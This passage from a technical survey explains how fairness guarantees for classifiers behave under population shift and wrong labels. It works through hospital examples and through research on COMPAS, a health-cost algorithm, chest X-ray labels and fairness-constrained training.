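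If the group itself is among the chosen features, the two conditions together imply, by Bayes' rule, that each group's base rate also stays the same. In terms of the chosen features, only the proportions of the groups can then change, which cannot affect any of the four criteria. The method works by removing troublesome features until the remaining shift is harmless. It cannot handle a change in a direct cause of the illness, such as more exposure to the virus within one age group, because the base rate would rise even if the classifier did not use exposure.

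Singh and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier is worst-case optimal for demographic parity and equal opportunity. Of all classifiers that meet the criterion, it has the lowest worst-case error across populations that satisfy the two conditions. Intuitively, this is because these populations include one where the discarded features add no information about illness. A classifier that relies on temperature cannot do better in that population and may do much worse. The theorem does not cover equalized odds, although the search for features does.

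A classifier that is optimal for the worst population can be less accurate than necessary in an ordinary one. When the simulated sites differed greatly, the classifier without temperature was both more accurate and fairer than one with all the features. It was still fair when the sites differed only slightly, but using temperature would have made it more accurate.

Singh and colleagues tested the method on intensive-care records of about 24,000 patients, predicting acute kidney injury with men and women as the groups. They removed half of the women from the training data and deleted the results of a blood test, a marker of kidney injury, for half of the patients in the test data. Based on the graph, the algorithm dropped that blood test. The fairness constraint then reduced the violation of equalized odds by 47% and lowered a measure of predictive performance by 0.8%. Both shifts were artificial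 and matched the graph exactly, so the experiment does not measure how often a graph drawn by doctors would be right.

### If only the mix of groups changes

A demographic shift in the protected groups does not change the fairness gap, but it can change the overall acceptance rate. STABLE, the training procedure of Taturyan and colleagues, therefore requires that rate to stay near a target $t$ for every mix of groups within a range.

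If $s$ is the share of group B and varies at random, the average squared distance from the target has two parts:

$$\text{gap}^2 \times \text{Var}(s) + (\text{average rate} - t)^2.$$

If a classifier accepts 40% of both groups and the target is 50%, the first part is zero and the second is 0.01. STABLE limits the sum of the two parts, so it is stricter than a constraint on demographic parity.

The procedure draws 30 values of $s$ and trains a separate classifier for each, on data reweighted to that mix of groups. The final classifier is a weighted average of these, usually with a few extra classifiers that allow a wider range of behaviour. The procedure chooses the weights that minimise the average loss, subject to the limit on the squared distance. This is a second-order cone program, which has a linear objective and a limit on the length of a vector, and existing solvers handle it quickly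 and reliably. The final classifier does not need group membership as an input when it makes a decision.

Taturyan and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the overall rate stays near the target for all mixes in the range at once. Suppose group B's share can be anywhere from 2% to 98%, and the hospital limits the gap to 0.01. The theorem then guarantees that the overall rate is within about 0.008 of the target, apart from sampling error. For equal opportunity, the same procedure stabilises the overall true positive rate.

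In their test on income data from California and 11 other states, they set the limit at 0.01:

| Method | Accuracy | Average demographic parity gap | Largest distance from target rate in any state |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.751 | 0.122 | 0.032 |
| Reductions method | 0.760 | 0.079 | 0.055 |
| STABLE | 0.764 | 0.052 | 0.015 |
| Shifty | 0.651 | 0.006 | 0.403 |

Shifty's results are consistent with the suspicion that it returned a classifier that makes nearly the same decision for everyone. STABLE did best on the quantity it was designed for, but its gap in the new states was still about five times the limit. Sampling error is unlikely to explain this, given the 80,000 training records. Other differences between the states, which the theorem does not cover, are a more likely cause.

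### If the hospital knows nothing about the new population

A hospital without ranges, files or a graph might hope that an ordinary fairness constraint will still protect it. Classifiers often predict less accurately for underrepresented groups, and a constraint makes training give those groups more weight. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, worked out when the constraint improves accuracy in the new population.

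They begin with risk parity, which requires the same average loss in each group, and assume that the loss within each group stays the same after the move. Let an unconstrained classifier have an error rate of $R_1$ in the majority group and a higher rate $R_0$ in the minority, and let a constrained one have the rate $R_F$ in both. The constraint reduces the overall error if the majority's share of the new population is below

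$$\frac{R_0 - R_F}{R_0 - R_1}.$$

Suppose the unconstrained classifier misclassifies 10% of the majority and 30% of the minority, and the constrained one misclassifies 18% of each. The formula gives a break-even majority share of 0.12/0.20, or 60%. If the majority makes up 80% of the training population, the constraint raises the overall error there from 14% to 18%. In a new population split equally between the groups, it lowers the error from 20% to 18%. If the minority is only slightly underrepresented in the training data, the usual trade-off between accuracy and fairness remains, and the constraint reduces accuracy in the new population too.

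Maity and colleagues show that a fairness constraint can be unsafe even if the best classifier for the new population is itself fair. Suppose the hospital can use a strict or a lenient rule in each group. The strict rule misses 50% of ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones, and the lenient rule misses 10% and wrongly flags 30%. The new population has 100 ill and 100 healthy patients in group A, and 200 of each in group B. The training data has the same composition, except that 170 of the ill patients in group B are missing.

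| Choice of rules | Errors in the training data | Errors in the new population |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient in A, strict in B | 75 | 160 |
| Strict in both | 95 | 180 |
| Lenient in both | 103 | 120 |

Without a constraint, the learning program selects the first row. Equalized odds rules out that row, but the program still uses the biased training data to choose among the remaining rows, and it selects the second because it has fewer errors in that data than the third. The constraint makes the classifier worse in the new population, even though the best choice there, the lenient rule in both groups, also satisfies equalized odds.

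Missing files can thus cause a constrained classifier to go wrong even when every remaining label is correct. Maity and colleagues derive exact conditions under which training with the constraint recovers the best classifier, but checking them requires knowing how the new population differs from the old one.

### When the population changes in some other way

Each method gives its assurance in return for a particular piece of knowledge:

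| Method | What the hospital must know | Criterion | Strength of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifty | Ranges for the proportions of a named attribute; all else stays the same within each category | Any criterion whose gap the test can bound | High confidence, approximate with the t-test |
| TAP-GPPS | New files with each patient's group; only base rates shift | Demographic parity | Error shrinks with more files, but the bound gives no number |
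| Robust training | New files with each patient's group; only the mix of features shifts | Equal opportunity, equalized odds or demographic parity | A penalty on the gap, without a certified limit |
| Causal feature selection | A correct causal graph | Demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds | The gap carries over to every population the graph allows, apart from sampling error |
| STABLE | Only the mix of the protected groups shifts | Demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds | High probability that the overall rate stays near the target for every mix in a range |
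| Ordinary constraint | Nothing | The chosen criterion, in the training population only | None after a shift |

Most methods in the wider literature are just as specialised. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* lists 26 methods, 19 of which address a single kind of shift. But Barrainkua and colleagues judge that most real changes combine several kinds.

If the assumption is wrong, the hospital usually gets no warning. For example, Shifty might certify a demographic parity gap below 0.05 for any share of women between 40% and 80%. If illness then becomes more common in group B, as in the example hospital, the gap is 0.12 and the certificate is false, even if the share of women has not changed.

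TAP-GPPS can give wrong risk estimates after a covariate shift. In the earlier example, more patients in group B had many risk factors, the acceptance rate rose to 0.594, and the true base rate became 0.49. The method would attribute the whole rise to a base-rate shift and estimate the base rate at 0.66. It would then raise the estimated risk of a patient with many risk factors from 73% to 88%, although that patient's risk had not changed. Demographic parity would still hold, since the hospital can count the flags, but a doctor who relied on the scores would overestimate the patient's risk.

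Both methods that use unlabelled files fail under concept shift. When the new drug protected some patients with many risk factors, the files looked the same as before and the classifier flagged the same 44%. TAP-GPPS would still estimate the base rate at 0.40, although it had fallen to 0.30. Robust training would find no difference between the old and new files, so it would correct nothing, although the true positive rate in group B had fallen from 0.80 to 0.73.

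## What happens to measured fairness when the labels are wrong?

Even a classifier built to be fair has to pass an audit, and the auditor measures the fairness gap using the labels in the hospital's files. This corresponds to the line in the worked bound where the hospital replaces recorded labels with true ones. Here we assume that the classifier is fixed and the population stays the same, so any difference between the measured gap and the real one comes from the labels. Wrong labels can also distort training, but that is a separate problem.

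### Errors that strike at random within a group

The simplest assumption is that label errors depend only on a patient's true label and group. Under this assumption, doctors may miss more illness in group B than in group A, but the patients they miss in group B are a random sample of the ill patients in that group.

Let $a$ be the share of a group's recorded positives who are in fact healthy, and $b$ the share of its recorded negatives who are in fact ill. An auditor who computes the true positive rate from the files averages over a mixture. A share $1-a$ of the recorded positives are ill, and the classifier flags them at the true positive rate. The rest are healthy, and it flags them at the false positive rate. The recorded negatives are a mixture too, so

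$$\text{observed TPR} = (1-a)\,\text{TPR} + a\,\text{FPR},$$
$$\text{observed FPR} = b\,\text{TPR} + (1-b)\,\text{FPR}.$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

$$\text{observed TPR} - \text{observed FPR} = (1-a-b)(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}).$$

Label errors move the measured true and false positive rates closer together, so the classifier looks less informative than it is. If this effect is larger in one group than in the other, the measured gap between the groups is wrong.

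The shares $a$ and $b$ start from the record, whereas noise rates start from the true label. Let $\rho_1$ be the noise rate among ill patients, $\rho_0$ the noise rate among healthy ones, and $\pi$ the base rate. Then

$$a = \frac{(1-\pi)\rho_0}{(1-\pi)\rho_0+\pi(1-\rho_1)}, \qquad b = \frac{\pi\rho_1}{\pi\rho_1+(1-\pi)(1-\rho_0)}.$$

Both depend on the base rate.

### Missed diagnoses in one group

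In the example hospital, both groups have a base rate of 0.4, and the classifier has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in each group. Suppose doctors miss 30% of the ill patients in group B and make no other errors.

| Group B, per 1,000 patients | Total | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, with a diagnosis | 280 | 224 | 0.80 |
| Ill, without a diagnosis | 120 | 96 | 0.80 |
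| Healthy | 600 | 120 | 0.20 |
| All recorded negatives | 720 | 216 | 0.30 |

Group B's observed true positive rate is still 0.80, but its observed false positive rate is 0.30, compared with 0.20 in group A. The auditor finds a gap of 0.10 that does not exist. Of the 216 supposed false alarms, 96 are ill patients whom the classifier flagged but the doctors missed. If a hospital raised group B's threshold to remove the apparent gap, it would flag fewer ill patients in group B, where its doctors already miss illnesses.

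Predictive parity also seems to fail, because only 224 of the 440 flagged patients in group B have a diagnosis. This gives an observed positive predictive value of 0.51, while the true value is 0.73.

The same errors can hide a real gap. If the false positive rate in group A were truly 0.30, the auditor would measure 0.30 in both groups and pass the classifier.

Measured equal opportunity is still correct because $a$ is zero. Everyone with a diagnosis is ill, and the diagnosed patients are a random sample of the ill. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, prove this for any amount of random under-recording. They also prove that the observed false positive rate is correct if the only errors are healthy people with a positive record, again at random.

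### Equal noise rates and unequal base rates

To see whether errors cancel when doctors are equally unreliable in both groups, suppose 10% of ill patients and 10% of healthy patients in each group have the wrong record. The base rate is 0.4 in group A and 0.2 in group B, and the classifier still satisfies equalized odds exactly.

| Per 1,000 patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, with a positive record | 360 | 180 |
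| Healthy, with a positive record | 60 | 80 |
| Share of recorded positives who are healthy ($a$) | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Observed true positive rate | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Observed false positive rate | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The auditor finds an equal opportunity gap of about 0.10. Healthy patients outnumber ill ones by four to one in group B, so the same noise rate puts more healthy people among its recorded positives. The effect is larger for rare conditions. At a base rate of 2%, these noise rates would reduce the observed true positive rate to 0.29.

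A comparison between groups can therefore be wrong even when the groups have equal noise rates. Label errors do not affect the measurement of demographic parity, because acceptance rates are calculated without the labels. In both examples, the auditor measures the acceptance rates correctly no matter how many diagnoses are wrong.

### Errors that depend on the person

Doctors are unlikely to miss patients at random. Someone with mild or unusual symptoms is harder to diagnose and probably gets a lower score from the classifier too. In the earlier example where the classifier rarely flagged undiagnosed patients, the observed true positive rate was 0.80 but the real one was 0.65. Even measurements of equal opportunity are therefore unreliable when label errors are related to the score.

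Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, drop the assumption of random errors. They use a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how far the true rates could be from the observed ones if the number of errors is known but not who has the wrong label. Their example is COMPAS, where the recorded label is rearrest and the true label is reoffending. They call people who reoffend without being caught "hidden recidivists."

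Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of a group with recorded label $i$ and decision $j$, so that $p_{01}$ is the share without a rearrest but with a high-risk rating. Let $\alpha_1$ be the share of the group who are hidden recidivists with a high-risk rating, $\alpha_0$ the share who are hidden recidivists with a low-risk rating, and $\alpha$ their sum. Moving these people from the recorded negatives to the positives gives the true rates:

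$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p_{01}-\alpha_1}{p_{00}+p_{01}-\alpha}, \qquad \text{TPR} = \frac{p_{11}+\alpha_1}{p_{10}+p_{11}+\alpha}, \qquad \text{PPV} = \frac{p_{11}+\alpha_1}{p_{01}+p_{11}}.$$

With $\alpha$ fixed, each rate depends only on $\alpha_1$. The bounds come from the two extremes, where all or none of the hidden recidivists have a high-risk rating.

The formulas assume for simplicity that nobody is arrested for a crime they did not commit and that the labels of black defendants are correct. The second assumption can also mean that $\alpha$ counts only the additional hidden reoffending among white defendants. The paper's supplement removes this second assumption.

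### COMPAS with equal reoffending rates

Many people concluded from the impossibility theorems that COMPAS's error rates were unequal because recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, and that the gap in error rates would disappear if the groups reoffended equally often. Fogliato and colleagues tested this by setting $\alpha$ to 0.12, which makes the true reoffending rates equal and implies that about a quarter of white reoffenders are not rearrested.

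The table applies their formulas to white defendants, using the recorded error rates in the paper.

| Share of hidden recidivists with a high-risk rating | FPR | TPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded, with no hidden recidivists | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| None | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| A quarter | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Half | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| All | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.94 |

In the recorded data, both the true and the false positive rate are lower for white defendants than for black defendants, so a fall in either white rate widens the gap in that rate. The white false positive rate falls if more than 23% of the hidden recidivists had a high-risk rating, and the white true positive rate falls if fewer than 52% did. Any share meets at least one of these conditions, so no pattern of hidden reoffending can shrink both gaps, and a share between 23% and 52% widens both. No pattern can close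 the false positive gap either, because the white rate can reach at most 0.29 and the black rate is nearly 0.46.

The gap in true positive rates would shrink only if COMPAS were better at identifying hidden recidivists than at identifying those the police caught. Fogliato and colleagues consider this unlikely. Predictive parity, which the developer cited in the score's defence, is also in doubt. If half the hidden recidivists had a high-risk rating, 77% of the white defendants with that rating would be reoffenders, compared with 59% in the records.

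Another defence was that COMPAS ranks people equally well in both groups. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a reoffender scores higher than someone who did not reoffend, is about 0.69 in each. If 5% of white defendants were hidden recidivists, the true value for that group could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76. If 12% were, it could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

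Calibration is even more sensitive to wrong labels. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score reoffend equally often regardless of group, and COMPAS passes a standard test of this on the rearrest data. It would fail if there were just 20 hidden reoffenders, all with a score of 8 out of 10. That pattern is contrived, but 30 would be enough even if no more than a tenth of the white reoffenders at any score were hidden.

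Label errors can also make a calibrated score look biased. Fogliato and colleagues fitted a score to sentencing data from Pennsylvania and found that it overestimated white offenders' risk of rearrest. If 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest, in the pattern most favourable to the score, it would have been calibrated for reoffending. In that case, an agency that lowered white offenders' scores to correct the apparent bias could have caused the score to underestimate their risk of reoffending.

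The true rates probably lie well inside the bounds, because hidden recidivists had a wide range of scores in simulations where the chance of getting caught rose or fell with a person's risk. But the recorded data alone are not enough to rule out the extremes.

The analysis also depends on which group has more hidden offenders, and this varies with the crime. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white people are at least as likely as black people to use or sell drugs, although black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. For violent crime, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) found a different pattern in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*. They studied about 3.5 million incidents from 16 US states, each with one offender and one victim. Once they accounted for the state, arrest rates for murder and rape were similar for black and white offenders.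 Arrest rates for assault and robbery were generally higher for white offenders, largely because police made fewer arrests in places where more of the offenders were black.

For those crimes, the hidden offenders may be disproportionately black, in which case the COMPAS calculation would have to be run in the opposite direction. The police data can't show whether this is so, because they leave out unreported crimes.

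### When the label measures something else

A hidden recidivist is mislabeled in a record that tracks the right quantity. An institution can also accurately record a different quantity and use it in place of the one it wants to measure. The commercial algorithm studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, for example, predicted the cost of care as a stand-in for the need for care.

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score for a programme of extra care, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The score was fair when measured against cost. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059, and the costs were about as close at other scores.

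Black patients were in worse health than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, 26.3% more than the 3.8 for White patients. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes.

Both results can hold because the relationship between spending and illness differs between the two groups. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimates how ill Black patients are. A better model or more data would only have made the cost predictions more accurate, and an auditor using cost as the label would have found no problem.

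To see how much the choice of label matters, the researchers trained three new models on the same features, without race, and compared the patients in the top 3% of each score:

| Label the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
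| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was reasonably good at finding patients who ranked high on the other two measures, so ordinary accuracy tests gave little reason to prefer one label over the others. But the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first row to the last.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost reduced that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

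The count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect label, because it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients see doctors less often than they need to, the count underestimates their illness and the real disparity is larger than the measured one. The blood tests and blood pressure readings are useful because they do not depend on a doctor's judgement, although patients still have to come in for them.

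### Which criteria are most fragile

Fogliato and colleagues derived their bounds by hand for one kind of error. Fawkes and colleagues automate the calculation. The auditor draws a causal graph that includes the group, the true label, the recorded label and the decision, and sets an upper limit on the share of labels that may be wrong. The auditor can also add assumptions, such as that there are no false arrests. A computer then searches all the populations that fit the graph, the data and the assumptions, and returns the smallest and largest possible fairness gaps. If the search stops early, the bounds are wider than necessary but still valid.

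The method reproduced the COMPAS bounds and showed how much they depend on assumptions. When Fawkes and colleagues removed the direct link between a person's features and the recorded label, so that errors were random within each group, the range for the true positive rate shrank to the single observed value. They warn that an unrealistic assumption can create a false sense of security this way, and advise auditors to run the analysis with few assumptions first.

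They then trained classifiers on 14 datasets that researchers commonly use to test fairness methods. For each dataset, they trained 18 classifiers, one for each combination of three model types and six fairness constraints. They analyzed wrong labels and two other problems. One is selection bias, in which some people's outcomes are missing from the data, such as whether rejected loan applicants would have repaid. The other is an institutional policy that affects the outcome, such as an interest rate that makes a loan harder to repay.

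On average across the datasets, the criteria came out in this order, from most to least robust:

1. Demographic parity, which does not use the outcome.
2. Equal true positive rates, or equal false positive rates, on their own.
3. Equalized odds, because its gap is the larger of those two.
4. Predictive parity.

The order of fragility varied by dataset. Predictive parity among flagged people was clearly the most fragile criterion on Adult, both COMPAS datasets, the Dutch census, and the bank marketing and credit card client data. Equal true positive rates and predictive parity among unflagged people tended to be the most fragile on the German credit data, law school records, Ricci promotion data and two sets of student records.

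For every criterion that uses the outcome, small amounts of error made the measured gap almost uninformative. For one classifier trained on the Adult dataset to satisfy equalized odds, the true gap could be as large as the metric allows when up to 5% of labels could be wrong and up to 5% of people could be missing from the data.

Simple arithmetic explains much of this result. Suppose group B makes up 10% of a hospital's patients, and 40% of the group are recorded as ill. The classifier flags 80% of those, or 3.2% of all patients. If up to 5% of all labels may be wrong, every one of these flagged patients could be healthy. The truly ill patients in group B would then all be unflagged, and the group's true positive rate would be zero. This pattern of errors is implausible, but the bound includes it because the data do not rule it out. An auditor who wants a narrower range has to use knowledge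 about how the errors arise.

That knowledge is often necessary because proxy labels are the norm in this field. According to the paper's summary, 69% of the benchmark datasets based on a real decision use proxy labels. The law school data, for instance, record students' performance after admission, an imperfect measure of the merit an admissions office wants to predict.

### Labels written by software

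Many recent datasets get their labels from programs, whose errors may be worse for some groups. Chest X-rays are the best-studied case. In the large public collections, software extracts labels such as "no finding" from radiologists' written reports.

A 2021 study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that classifiers trained on these labels missed disease most often in patients who belonged to more than one disadvantaged group. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning* (2022) replies that the labels are too noisy to distinguish a biased classifier from a biased dataset, though it does not suggest that the classifiers are fair. On one collection, the "no finding" label agreed with radiologists' labels with an F1 score of only about 0.76. The F1 score combines missed cases and false detections, and a perfect score is 1.

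*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) checked the labels by having a radiologist reread the reports. The radiologist did not see the images or any other information about the patients, so this check could not detect errors in the original reports. The labeling software's accuracy did not differ significantly between sexes or ethnic groups. It did vary with age, and label errors may explain why classifiers performed poorly for patients aged 80 and over.

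Language models now also label data, often for questions on which people disagree, such as whether a comment is offensive. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared three models with human annotators on four such tasks. The models' agreement with the annotators depended mainly on how much the annotators disagreed with one another, rather than on demographic differences. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found no significant differences between demographic groups on two datasets, but on a third, the model disagreed with Black evaluators 38% of the time and with evaluators from other ethnic groups 23% to 30% of the time.

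A difference of that size could create a false gap in an audit. Suppose labels are wrong at random for 38% of group B and 25% of group A, both groups have a base rate of 0.4, and the classifier has the hospital's error rates. By the identities, the observed true positive rate is then 0.51 in group B and 0.60 in group A, although the real rate is 0.80 in both. Finding that a model labels every group equally accurately would not rule out a false gap, because one would still appear if the base rates differed, as in the example with 10% errors.

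Recent tools try to determine from the data alone whether a gap comes from the labels or the classifier, with mixed success. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested a diagnostic on synthetic patient data, where they knew the cause of every gap. It identified the cause in all 144 controlled cases. But it relies on a list of the features that stand in for group membership. When that list was wrong, it recognised none of the 48 gaps that the classifier had caused, and gave no warning.

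Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, study datasets whose labels are outlines drawn on medical and other images. Annotators may draw looser outlines for one group, and the usual overlap score does not show whether an outline is too large or too small. Their audit trains a model on part of the data and finds places in the rest where the model's confident predictions differ from the annotator's labels. The direction of these differences can show whether annotators outlined one group differently from another. But if the model has learned the annotators' mistakes, or makes systematic mistakes of its own, the audit will be wrong about the labels, so Parikh and colleagues treat its results as proxies that need independent checking.

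## Does a fairness constraint help or harm when the training labels are wrong?

A hospital that trains a classifier under a fairness constraint uses its labels both to count the classifier's errors and to check the constraint, so wrong labels distort both. Two results about the outcome seem to contradict each other. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that a constraint can lead training on biased data to the classifier that is best for the true labels. Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, prove that a constraint on noisy labels can produce a classifier whose flags carry no information.

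The difference comes from the direction of the errors. Doctors in Blum and Stangl's setting only miss illness, while those in Wang and colleagues' setting also diagnose it in healthy people. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the difference to earlier work assuming the same noise in every group, but Blum and Stangl put errors only in the disadvantaged group.

### When doctors miss illness in one group

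Suppose the hospital trains on the files of 3,000 patients in group A and 1,000 in group B. In each group, half of the patients have many risk factors. Of those, 80% are ill, compared with 20% of the rest. The best classifier flags everyone with many risk factors, and its true positive rate is 0.8 in both groups. Doctors diagnose group A correctly but miss half of the ill patients in group B, at random:

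| Group B | Patients | Ill | With a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many risk factors | 500 | 400 | 200 |
| Few risk factors | 500 | 100 | 50 |

Only 40% of the patients in group B with many risk factors have a diagnosis. A learning program that minimises errors against the recorded diagnoses will therefore flag nobody in group B. In experiments on real data, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative. This had a strong effect on fairness, much larger than that of removing members of the group from the data. Even with weak label bias, leaving the group out of the training data was better than including it.

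Now let the hospital require equal opportunity, checked on the recorded labels. These are the main choices:

| Whom the classifier flags | Observed TPR in A and B | Errors by recorded labels | Errors by true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many risk factors in A, nobody in B | 0.8 and 0 | 850 | 1,100 |
| Many risk factors in both groups | 0.8 and 0.8 | 950 | 800 |
| Nobody | 0 and 0 | 1,750 | 2,000 |
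| Everyone | 1 and 1 | 2,250 | 2,000 |

Without the constraint, the program chooses the first row. Equal opportunity rules out that row, and of the remaining options, flagging patients with many risk factors in both groups has the fewest recorded errors. This is also the best classifier for the true labels, so the constraint reduces the true errors from 1,100 to 800. Under the constraint, the program can flag no one in group B only if it also flags no one in group A, which would add many recorded errors because group A's labels are correct.

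Blum and Stangl prove a general version. Let $s$ be group B's share of the patients, and let $\eta$ be the share of patients whose true label differs from the best classifier's decision, here 0.2. Let $\rho$ be the share of ill patients in group B whom doctors miss. Files may also be missing from group B, so let $\beta_1$ and $\beta_0$ be the shares of its ill and healthy patients whose files remain. Training under equal opportunity recovers the best classifier if

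$$(1-s)(1-2\eta) + s\big[(1-\eta)\beta_1(1-2\rho) - \eta\beta_0\big] > 0,$$
$$(1-s)(1-2\eta) + s\big[(1-\eta)\beta_0 - \eta\beta_1(1-2\rho)\big] > 0.$$

The first inequality ensures that the best classifier has fewer recorded errors than flagging nobody, and the second that it has fewer than flagging everyone. If no files are missing, the second always holds and the first simplifies to

$$2s\rho(1-\eta) < 1-2\eta.$$

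In the example, the left side is 0.2 and the right side is 0.6. The condition would hold even if doctors missed almost every ill patient in group B. If the two groups were equally large, the condition would fail once doctors missed more than 75% of those patients. The program would then flag nobody in either group, whereas without the constraint it would have flagged the right patients in group A. A constraint can therefore do harm even in Blum and Stangl's model.

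Their proof has three steps:

1. The best classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the recorded labels, because random missed diagnoses and random missing files leave its observed true positive rate unchanged.
2. Any other classifier that satisfies the constraint leaves out some patients whom the best classifier flags, adds some whom it does not flag, or both. Where it does both, undoing some of each keeps the observed true positive rate fixed and reduces the recorded errors. This continues until only one kind of difference remains in each group, and the constraint then forces it to be equally large in both.
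3. The number of recorded errors changes linearly with the size of that difference. The minimum must therefore be at one end of the range, which means the best classifier, flagging nobody or flagging everyone. The two inequalities exclude the last two.

### Why the choice of criterion matters

Equalized odds would exclude the best classifier in this example. Of the 750 patients in group B without a diagnosis, 300 have many risk factors, so the observed false positive rate is 0.4, compared with 0.2 in group A. If the hospital were missing files instead of diagnoses, equalized odds would work as well as equal opportunity, because losing the files of half the ill patients at random changes neither the true nor the false positive rate.

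Demographic parity has the opposite weakness. Suppose half of each group is ill, the best classifier makes no errors, and half of the ill patients' files in group B are missing. The best classifier then flags half of group A but only a third of the remaining files in group B, so a demographic parity constraint rules it out.

Blum and Stangl conclude from such cases that demographic parity is inadequate for missed diagnoses too. That doesn't follow, because a missed diagnosis leaves the acceptance rate unchanged. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024) derives a separate condition for demographic parity. If no files are missing, this condition simplifies to the one for equal opportunity. But the paper's theorem also implies that training under demographic parity recovers the best classifier in the missing-files example. That is impossible,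 because the best classifier there violates demographic parity.

Instead of using a constraint, the hospital could count each diagnosed patient in group B more than once. In the main example, a weight of 3 gives group B equal numbers of diagnosed and undiagnosed patients, as in group A. Patients with many risk factors then count as 600 positives and 300 negatives, so the program flags them. Blum and Stangl prove that this works when only diagnoses are missing or only files of ill patients are missing, but it can fail when diagnoses and files are both missing. Suppose a quarter of group A is diagnosed and 100 of the 400 patients in group B are ill, but doctors miss 50 of them and the hospital loses the files of 200 healthy patients in group B. A quarter of the remaining 200 patients have a diagnosis, the same share as in group A, so the weights stay at 1 and don't correct for the missed diagnoses.

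### Relaxing the assumptions

Blum and Stangl assume equal base rates, unlimited data and a classifier that may use a separate rule for each group. They also assume that the best classifier is equally likely to be wrong about every patient. Sharma and Deshpande relax this last assumption in three ways:

- The chance of a wrong decision may vary between patients if it never exceeds some limit $\delta$ below one half. The two inequalities, with $\delta$ in place of $\eta$, are then sufficient. Both groups must still have the same base rate, and the best classifier must flag the same share of each.
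- Patients' risks may follow any pattern if the comparison is with a classifier that may abstain. It flags patients whose chance of illness is at least $1-\delta$, declines to flag those whose chance is at most $\delta$, and leaves the rest to a doctor. If it satisfies equal opportunity on the patients it decides, and the same inequalities hold, training under the constraint gives those patients the same decisions.
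- The hospital may use any family of classifiers if the best one satisfies equal opportunity and is robust, meaning that it remains the best when patients' chances of illness change slightly. If no files are missing, the condition is $s\rho \le \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ measures how much change the classifier tolerates. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and a quarter of the patients in group B, doctors may miss at most 20% of the group's ill patients.

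Their proofs use the fact that random missed diagnoses lower every group B patient's apparent risk but don't change how those patients rank by risk. A suitable threshold for the group can therefore undo the effect.

None of these results covers diagnoses that doctors miss more often in some patients than in others. Suppose doctors in group B miss only the 100 ill patients with few risk factors. Without a constraint, the program finds the best classifier, because 80% of the patients with many risk factors have a diagnosis. But that classifier's observed true positive rate is 1 in group B and 0.8 in group A. The program can satisfy equal opportunity with the least loss of accuracy if it stops flagging a fifth of group B's patients with many risk factors. The real true positive rate in group B then falls from 0.80 to 0.64, so the constraint harms the group whose illness doctors already miss.

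Evidence from real labels is scarce because few datasets contain both biased and unbiased labels. *ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark for fairness methods, trained several methods on the biased labels of one such dataset, which covers school performance. As the fairness constraint became stronger, accuracy fell on the biased test labels but rose on the unbiased ones. Methods that seemed to offer the better trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones, so a hospital that compared methods by accuracy on its recorded labels could choose the wrong one. These results agree with Blum and Stangl's theory, but they come from only one dataset.

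### When healthy people get a diagnosis

Now suppose doctors in group B find every case of illness but also diagnose a random 30% of healthy patients with it. Then 430 of the 500 patients with many risk factors have a diagnosis, as do 220 of the 500 with few. Without a constraint, the program still finds the best classifier.

That classifier's observed true positive rate in group B is 430/650, or 0.66, because many of the recorded positives are healthy. To raise it to group A's 0.8, the program also flags about 205 patients in group B with few risk factors, of whom 164 are healthy. The group's real false positive rate rises from 0.20 to 0.53, and its real true positive rate rises from 0.80 to 0.88. The two groups' real true positive rates were equal before the constraint and now differ by 0.08.

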